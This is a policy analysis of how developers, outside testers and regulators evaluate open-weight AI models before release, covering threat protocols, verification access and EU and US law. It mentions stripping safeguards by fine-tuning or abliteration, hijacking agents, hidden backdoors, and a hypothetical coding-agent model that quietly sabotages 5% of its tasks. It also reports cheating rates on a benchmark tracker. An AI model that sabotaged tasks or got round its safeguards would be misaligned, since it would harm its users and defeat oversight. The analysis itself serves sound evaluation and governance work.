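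The bottom row is the weakest part of all four, partly because results are often inconclusive. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* cites Anthropic's admission in February 2026 that, after extensive tests, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic released that model behind filters and could still restrict it later. A developer about to publish weights needs to know in advance whether an inconclusive result should stop the release. Tse and colleagues say only that the decision should reflect the uncertainty, and Thinking Machines lists this as a question it has not yet answered.

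### One imagined release, two verdicts

Suppose a company wants to publish the weights of an imaginary model called Heron. Heron scores 52 on a hacking test, compared with 51 for the best existing open model and 85 for the leading closed model. Heron doesn't refuse any of the tasks, so a copy trained to comply also scores 52. A copy given several weeks of further training in hacking scores 66.

Following the approach Thinking Machines used for Inkling, Heron's developer compares the compliant copy with existing open models. The difference is one point, which is probably noise. Thinking Machines considers such a result necessary but not sufficient, so the developer also checks whether Heron is unusually cheap or easy to adapt. It isn't, and the developer publishes the weights.

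Under the Concordia AI and Z.ai framework, the company has to consider what a well-resourced attacker could extract, so it uses the score of 66. If it has set its warning level for modified open models at 65, as in the earlier arithmetic, Heron falls in the yellow zone. The company gives security partners access first and withholds the weights.

The verdicts differ mainly because the hacking-trained copy exists, and is counted, in only one of the two cases. But if the company gave the best rival open model the same training and it reached 65, Heron would add only one point to what attackers could already achieve. Tse and colleagues also accept that a model adds minimal risk if it merely replicates cheap, available capabilities, and the company could use that to argue for full release. The framework has no rule for choosing between the two findings, so the choice is left to the company, which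 wants to publish.

If the modified rival reached only 55, the company would clearly be right to hold Heron back, and the test on compliant copies would have missed the danger. So the company should train the rival before deciding, although neither protocol explicitly requires it.

If Heron instead had no unusual hacking ability, even after training, but quietly sabotaged 5% of its tasks as a coding agent, far more than other open models do, the verdicts could easily be reversed. Testers with Apollo Research's assignment would look for sabotage and might well find it, which would give the company grounds to delay the release. A company that followed the framework's list of risks might never test for sabotage, and would place Heron in the green zone.

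### Agent frameworks

These protocols are mainly about models, but sabotage by a coding agent is a failure of a whole system. Tse and colleagues come closest to covering agents, since they call for a new test when a model's tool use or agent abilities change and count agent engineering among a professional attacker's skills. Thinking Machines tested Inkling for misuse with tools, and Meta examines how models behave with greater autonomy and whether the controls on them work. Neither Tse and colleagues nor Thinking Machines specifies which agent framework to test in, although Niu's results suggest that a developer could make the same model look dangerous or fairly safe through its choice of framework.

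The rule on re-testing has a similar gap. If OpenClaw's developers add a new way for agents to run commands, every open model that works with OpenClaw gains an ability. The framework doesn't require Z.ai to test GLM-5.2 again, because Z.ai hasn't changed the model. The framework also places no duty on OpenClaw's developers.

In its deployment guide, described in the previous section, IMDA asks the organization that deploys an agent to test it. These tests cover the actual combination of model, framework, skills and permissions, which no developer can know in advance. But they happen after the weights are public, and a failed test stops only that deployment, not the release. The tests are also meant to protect honest owners. An attacker who builds an agent to break into networks wants it to ignore approval requirements and won't run the tests.

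A model developer could close part of the gap by testing each release candidate in two or three widely used frameworks, with default settings, and publishing the framework versions used. For dangerous abilities, the highest score should count. The developer should report hijacking results separately for each framework, because an owner needs the figure for the one they use. Framework developers could also run a short, fixed set of tests on the most popular open models before each major update. OpenClaw changes so often that these tests would have to be automatic, and they would catch only the failures that somebody had thought to test for.

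## Who verifies the results, and with what access

Under most of these protocols, the developer runs the tests, interprets them and decides whether to publish the weights. Outsiders then have to decide how much to trust the results. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that more companies had evaluated their models for serious risks, but that the external reviews were "far from independent". The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) found that company safety frameworks had become more complete but sometimes still lacked genuinely independent audits.

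### Five levels of verification

An outsider can check a developer's work to very different degrees:

1. **The developer publishes a result.** Moonshot compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with a version that had kept its hacking data, but it released only the version with the cuts, so nobody else can repeat the comparison.
2. **An outsider reviews the method.** METR read OpenAI's plan for attacking gpt-oss and recommended changes, but ran no tests itself.
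3. **An outsider reproduces the result.** Qi and colleagues repeated the developers' own attacks on two tamper-resistant models and found that the attacks often worked.
4. **An outsider runs new tests.** CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on private benchmarks as well as public ones.
5. **A law requires an audit.** Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). No developer has yet had to undergo one.

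These checks catch different errors. A reviewer who only reads the method can spot a badly designed test but has to trust the numbers. Repeating a test exposes lucky results and mistakes, but an exact repetition keeps any flaw in the design. For example, anyone who had exactly repeated the first knowledge test of the early TAR model would have been misled in the same way.

New tests avoid this problem but don't always settle disagreements. CAISI and DeepSeek gave very different estimates of how far V4 Pro trailed the frontier, largely because they used different benchmarks.

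A developer can't refuse a check that the law requires, but the requirement doesn't make the check thorough. An auditor who only confirmed that a developer had followed its own safety framework would do less testing than Qi and colleagues did voluntarily.

### Who the verifiers are

| Verifier | Access | Resources | Interests | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Everything, including training data | Usually the largest | Want to release and sell the model | Can withhold weights but not recall them |
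| Government institutes | Public weights, and unreleased models by agreement | Specialist staff and considerable computing | Serve their own government's priorities | Mostly publish and advise; the European Commission can restrict a model |
| Nonprofits | Public weights, and unreleased models by invitation | Limited, often from donations | Need developers to keep inviting them | Publish |
| Testing firms | Public weights and clients' unreleased models | Fees and investment | Sell services to companies they assess | Publish and advise clients |
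| Academics | Mostly public weights | Little computing | Gain from striking results | Publish |
| Hosting platforms | Every uploaded file, and download counts | Skilled staff, but thousands of uploads a day | Want people to use the site | Can label or remove files |
| Deployers | Their own agent, settings and logs | From one laptop to a bank's security team | Want the agent to work | Can fix or switch off their own copy |

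The developer has the best access but the most to lose from a bad result. Academics can publish freely about a model they download, but few could afford to attack one on the scale OpenAI did.

Donations can fill some of this gap. RAND's *Canary* describes a project in which METR and RAND, a nonprofit research institute, use philanthropic money to study frontier models before release. This makes the testers less dependent on developers' fees, but they still need permission to access an unreleased closed model.

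### What conflicts of interest do and don't imply

METR reviewed gpt-oss under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the text before publication. METR says this process didn't change its conclusions but did lead to one material edit. METR removed a mention of differences between the published paper and an earlier draft because OpenAI considers its drafts confidential. The mention was part of METR's discussion of OpenAI's missing criteria for the High level.

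The edit concerned the one urgent recommendation that METR thought OpenAI had not fully addressed, and readers can't tell what the comparison would have shown. Still, the agreement isn't evidence that OpenAI softened the verdict, since METR published its complaint about the criteria and disclosed the edit.

Such terms aren't unique to METR. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes an arrangement in which outside evaluators may publish independently, but only after the company has reviewed and possibly redacted the text. An evaluator who downloads an open model needs no such approval, so Z.ai had no veto over CAISI's report on GLM-5.2.

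CAISI has a different problem, because it is a US agency instructed to assess Chinese models that compete with American ones. It also has a closer relationship with the American developers, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both given it special access to their safeguards. An agency in this position could choose benchmarks that exaggerate the gap between the two countries' models, even if all the numbers it published were correct.

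CAISI's record gives some reason to trust its results. It reproduced two of Z.ai's own scores and said GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. UK AISI, which answers to a different government, also found that open models lag closed ones by several months. CAISI's results on its private benchmarks most need outside confirmation, because nobody else can rerun those tests.

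Paul Christiano, a senior technical adviser at CAISI, has joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. The foundation says he will recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations. The second recusal matters because without it he could still have worked on evaluations of OpenAI's Chinese rivals. But it also means that CAISI loses an experienced researcher from its evaluations.

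Christiano joins a safety committee chaired by Zico Kolter, the co-founder and chief scientist of Gray Swan. When OpenAI announced Kolter's appointment to its board, it described him as Gray Swan's chief technical adviser, which understates his connection to Gray Swan. An OpenAI model later had the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's tracker.

According to iAfrica, Gray Swan funds its own public evaluations and controls the findings. Developers therefore didn't buy their places in the ranking, but Gray Swan still earns money from developers it ranks. Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and ByteDance as customers. It also describes Cygnal, a Gray Swan product that blocks harmful prompts and outputs, so evidence that models are easy to hijack helps the company sell it.

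Two of those customers, xAI and Google DeepMind, had models with very high cheating rates, which makes simple favoritism unlikely. NVIDIA, which built benchmarks with Gray Swan, also did badly. But NVIDIA knows these tests unusually well, so if its next model does much better, outsiders will want to see the improvement on tests it didn't help design.

Z.ai helped write the Concordia AI framework, which is a more ordinary conflict of interest, since companies often help write their industry's standards. Its involvement doesn't make the framework lenient. Tse and colleagues call for malicious fine-tuning before any open release, which most developers don't do. But they require a third-party audit only for models beyond the closed frontier. Z.ai's models have so far been behind that frontier, so the audit requirement doesn't yet apply to them.

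### Whether anyone can verify an open-weight model

Supporters of open weights often argue that anyone can check an open model. Researchers do use open models in more ways than closed ones. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, examined about 250 papers that needed access to weights and more than 130 that used closed models. They found eight ways of using a model in research. Five were possible only with the weights, including compressing a model and combining it with others. Two more, fine-tuning and examining a model's internals, mostly required the weights. The eighth, prompting, did not require them, and it was almost the only way researchers used closed models.

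The sample shows what access to weights makes possible, but it provides little evidence about frontier models because most of its open models had 7 to 70 billion parameters and could run on one processor or a small cluster.

A model with 2.8 trillion weights is at least 40 times as large. At 8 bits per weight, it takes up 2.8 terabytes, which would fill 35 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each and leave no room for processing prompts. If an evaluator needed 40 processors for three weeks at $3 an hour each, the bill would be about $60,000. A worst-case test would cost more because it involves fine-tuning, which needs considerably more memory than running the model. A university group could test a small open model thoroughly but might manage only a few experiments on a model this large, or have to use a heavily compressed copy.

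Outsiders can measure how well Kimi K3.1 Pro hacks, but without the training data they can't confirm what Moonshot removed from it, however much funding they have.

Testing also tends to start late. CAISI finished its work on GLM-5.2 three weeks after the model became publicly available to download. Early access doesn't always help much. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some outside testers now get days instead of weeks with a model before release. They often share a single connection with a usage cap, and the cost of large tests is becoming prohibitive. Testers can run public weights without the usage cap, but by then the release can't be reversed.

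OpenAI invited the public to test gpt-oss through a contest with $500,000 in prizes, launched around the time of the release. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, praises the invitation but questions who decides what counts as evidence. OpenAI asked for vulnerabilities that nobody had reported before but did not make clear which ones it already knew about. Because the weights are open, a contestant whose discovery fell outside the rules could still publish it, and others could check it on the same files.

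So only a weaker version of the claim is true. Outsiders need no permission to run the tests, but fewer can afford them as models grow, and they usually start too late to prevent the release.

### Three levels of access

Companies can voluntarily follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Those that sign the Code must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but it doesn't define "appropriate" in practical terms. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels, each covering access to the model, information about it and time to test it.

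At Access Level 1 (AL1), evaluators can send prompts and read the model's answers and written reasoning. They can also test versions without safety training and receive basic information about the model. Charnock and colleagues consider this suitable for minor updates or low-risk models. AL2 adds fine-tuning, the probabilities of possible next tokens, and more detail on the developer's own tests. It suits a model with a significant jump in capability. AL3 adds full access to the model's internal activity, internal reports, and a detailed breakdown of the training data. It might suit a case where the release decision depends on the evaluation.

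The first two levels give evaluators at least 20 business days, which the Code treats as appropriate for most evaluations, and AL3 gives them more. In practice, outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less.

| What the evaluator gets | Level | Do open weights provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, answers and written reasoning | AL1 | Yes |
| A version without safety training | AL1 | No, but abliteration gives a rough substitute |
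| Copies saved during training | AL1 | Only if the developer publishes them |
| Topics excluded from training; list of safeguards | AL1 | Only if the developer publishes them |
| At least 20 business days | AL1 | Yes, but usually after release |
| Fine-tuning and token probabilities | AL2 | Yes |
| Detailed methods of internal tests | AL2 | Sometimes |
| Internal activity and custom training methods | AL3 | Yes |
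| Data breakdown and full internal reports | AL3 | Rarely |

Token probabilities show why deeper access can save so much work. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer 1% of the time. An evaluator who can only collect answers and wants a standard error of 0.2 percentage points needs

n = (0.01 × 0.99) / 0.002² ≈ 2,475

samples. With the weights, the evaluator can read the probability directly from a single run.

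Each level includes everything in the levels below it. An ordinary open-weight release therefore gives the deepest access to the model but doesn't reach even AL1, because the developer may not say which topics it excluded from training or which safeguards it used. Charnock and colleagues stress that one kind of access can't replace another. For example, some backdoors are very hard to find by prompting, even with the full dataset. They also note that full internal access has proved most useful on open models and that outside evaluators had not tried it on closed ones.

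The levels are a proposal, and matching them to the Code's wording is the researchers' own interpretation. But a developer about to publish its weights could adopt AL3 more easily than a closed developer. It doesn't need to worry about an evaluator leaking the weights, since they will soon be public, so its only secrets are the data and internal reports.

### What EU law requires of open models

The AI Act gives developers of open models some exemptions, which end when a model poses "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model does if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations (floating-point operations, or FLOP). According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer can contest this by arguing that its model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, according to the FAQ, if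 its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

Below that level, the developer of a freely licensed open model doesn't have to keep technical documentation for the authorities or give it to companies that build on the model, but still has to publish a summary of the training content and have a copyright policy. The exemption is based on the idea that openness already provides transparency, but the exempted documents include details of the training and testing data, which outsiders most often lack.

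Above it, the developer must evaluate the model, including by attacking it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, whether or not the model is open. Protection from theft means little once anyone can download the weights. Reporting incidents is also difficult because the developer can't see how people use private copies.

EU law does not specify how much evaluation is enough. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (Mougán, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) explains that EU measures must be suitable, necessary and no more burdensome than their benefits justify. Regulators have no established method for applying this to AI tests. They would struggle to decide, for example, whether a developer must spend a million dollars attacking its own model, as OpenAI's threat model implies, or may stop after spending an afternoon on abliteration.

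The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026. Its AI Office sent its first requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some of the requests covered independent external evaluations and monitoring after release, Mondaq reports. Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to عرب 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A request isn't a finding that a company broke the law, but ignoring one or answering it misleadingly can cost the company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

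If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure test environments. A draft of the detailed procedural rules allowed it to demand a model's weights, source code and permission to modify the model, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. The Commission already has most of this access when a model is open. For open models, its power to demand documents is more useful, because it can obtain information about the training that no download contains.

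A Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). This is its strongest power, but it is much weaker against open-weight models, because an order could stop further distribution without bringing back downloaded copies.

The period before release therefore matters most, but the law is less clear about it. 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) argues that EU duties begin only when a company places a model on the market, which leaves models in internal testing outside the rules. Once open weights are placed on the market, the release can't be reversed. Under the stricter reading in the Commission's guidance, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold, and the duties apply from the moment it does. The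 Commission could then ask for tests before anyone can download the weights. The guidance isn't binding, though, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

### State laws in the United States

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI developers, but only Illinois requires an outside audit. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) summarizes the California and New York laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days. From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours.

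New York's revenue limit spares small companies the burden of compliance, but revenue is a poor measure of a model's danger when anyone can download it for free. A developer with few paying customers could release a model as capable as any in this comparison and have no obligations under New York's rules.

California also counts the computing used for retraining toward a model's total, as 虎嗅网 explains, and the Illinois law covers development as well as deployment. These provisions reach further back into training than the EU's rule on market placement, but the main disclosure duties still take effect at deployment.

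Illinois's annual audits could become the strongest outside check on American developers, but they don't have to come before any particular release. A company audited in January could publish a dangerous open model in February, and an auditor might not examine that decision until the following year. For open weights, an audit for each major release would be more useful than an annual one.

### Who answers for a derivative

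Under the European Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes its provider, with legal duties of their own, only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. If the modifier doesn't know that figure, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for others, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

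This limit is far too high to catch most dangerous changes. The longest fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 300 million tokens on a model trained on roughly 500 billion. Compute scales roughly with the number of tokens, so the attack took about 0.06% of the original training compute, and the limit is more than 500 times higher. Abliteration involves no further training.

Even a wealthy attacker would probably stay below the limit. Suppose a processor rents for $3 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A million dollars then buys

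(1,000,000 / 3) × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP,

about a seventh of the limit for a model with systemic risk. The biology start-up that METR imagined, which retrains gpt-oss and publishes the result, could spend millions without becoming a provider.

The limit makes sense as protection for a hospital that adapts a model to its own records, but it is only indicative. Technology's Legal Edge notes that the test is whether the change to a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk is significant, which the Commission judges case by case. The Commission could therefore argue that an abliterated model differs significantly from the original, although it says in its own guidance that most fine-tuning creates no new duties.

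According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a modifier who becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk must meet all the duties of that role, including notifying the Commission. A company could do this, but someone who uploads a modified model under a pseudonym almost certainly won't, and the Commission may not be able to find them.

The original developer is easier to find. The AI Act requires it to assess risks that stem from the use of its model, and modifying an open model is a predictable use of it. A regulator could reasonably read this as a duty to test modified copies before release, as OpenAI and the Apertus team did. That would be fairer than holding Z.ai responsible for everything strangers later do with GLM-5.2, and more practical than pursuing the makers of 8,000 abliterated models.

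### Who answers for a volunteer-run agent framework

OpenClaw has no weights of its own, so the EU's rules for general-purpose models don't directly apply to it. When several parties develop a model together, the provider is typically the group's coordinator, or sometimes the group itself, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. By analogy, OpenClaw's provider would likely be the OpenClaw Foundation rather than the volunteers who contribute code. But a project without a foundation might have no obvious coordinator.

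The Act's rules for AI systems fit better, but they depend heavily on what a system is for. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) points out that agents are hard to classify because their intended purpose is often unclear. OpenClaw can tidy a folder or rank job applicants, and EU law treats only the second use as high-risk. A company that turns OpenClaw into a recruitment tool may become the provider of a high-risk system and take on a provider's testing duties. Those duties don't apply until December 2, 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

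Supervision also depends on who assembled the agent. The AI Office supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying model, while national authorities supervise most others. If Moonshot offers KimiClaw with its own Kimi model in the EU, the AI Office could examine both together. If a German company connects OpenClaw to GLM-5.2, the AI Office would supervise Z.ai's model and a German authority would supervise the agent. Niu's results suggest that much of the risk comes from the combination of model and framework, so neither regulator could judge that risk well without the other's information.

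For now, only an agent's owner has both the complete agent and the power to change it. A bank's security team can run the tests IMDA recommends and refuse to deploy an agent that fails. Someone who installs OpenClaw on a laptop has the same responsibility but probably won't know that there is anything to test.
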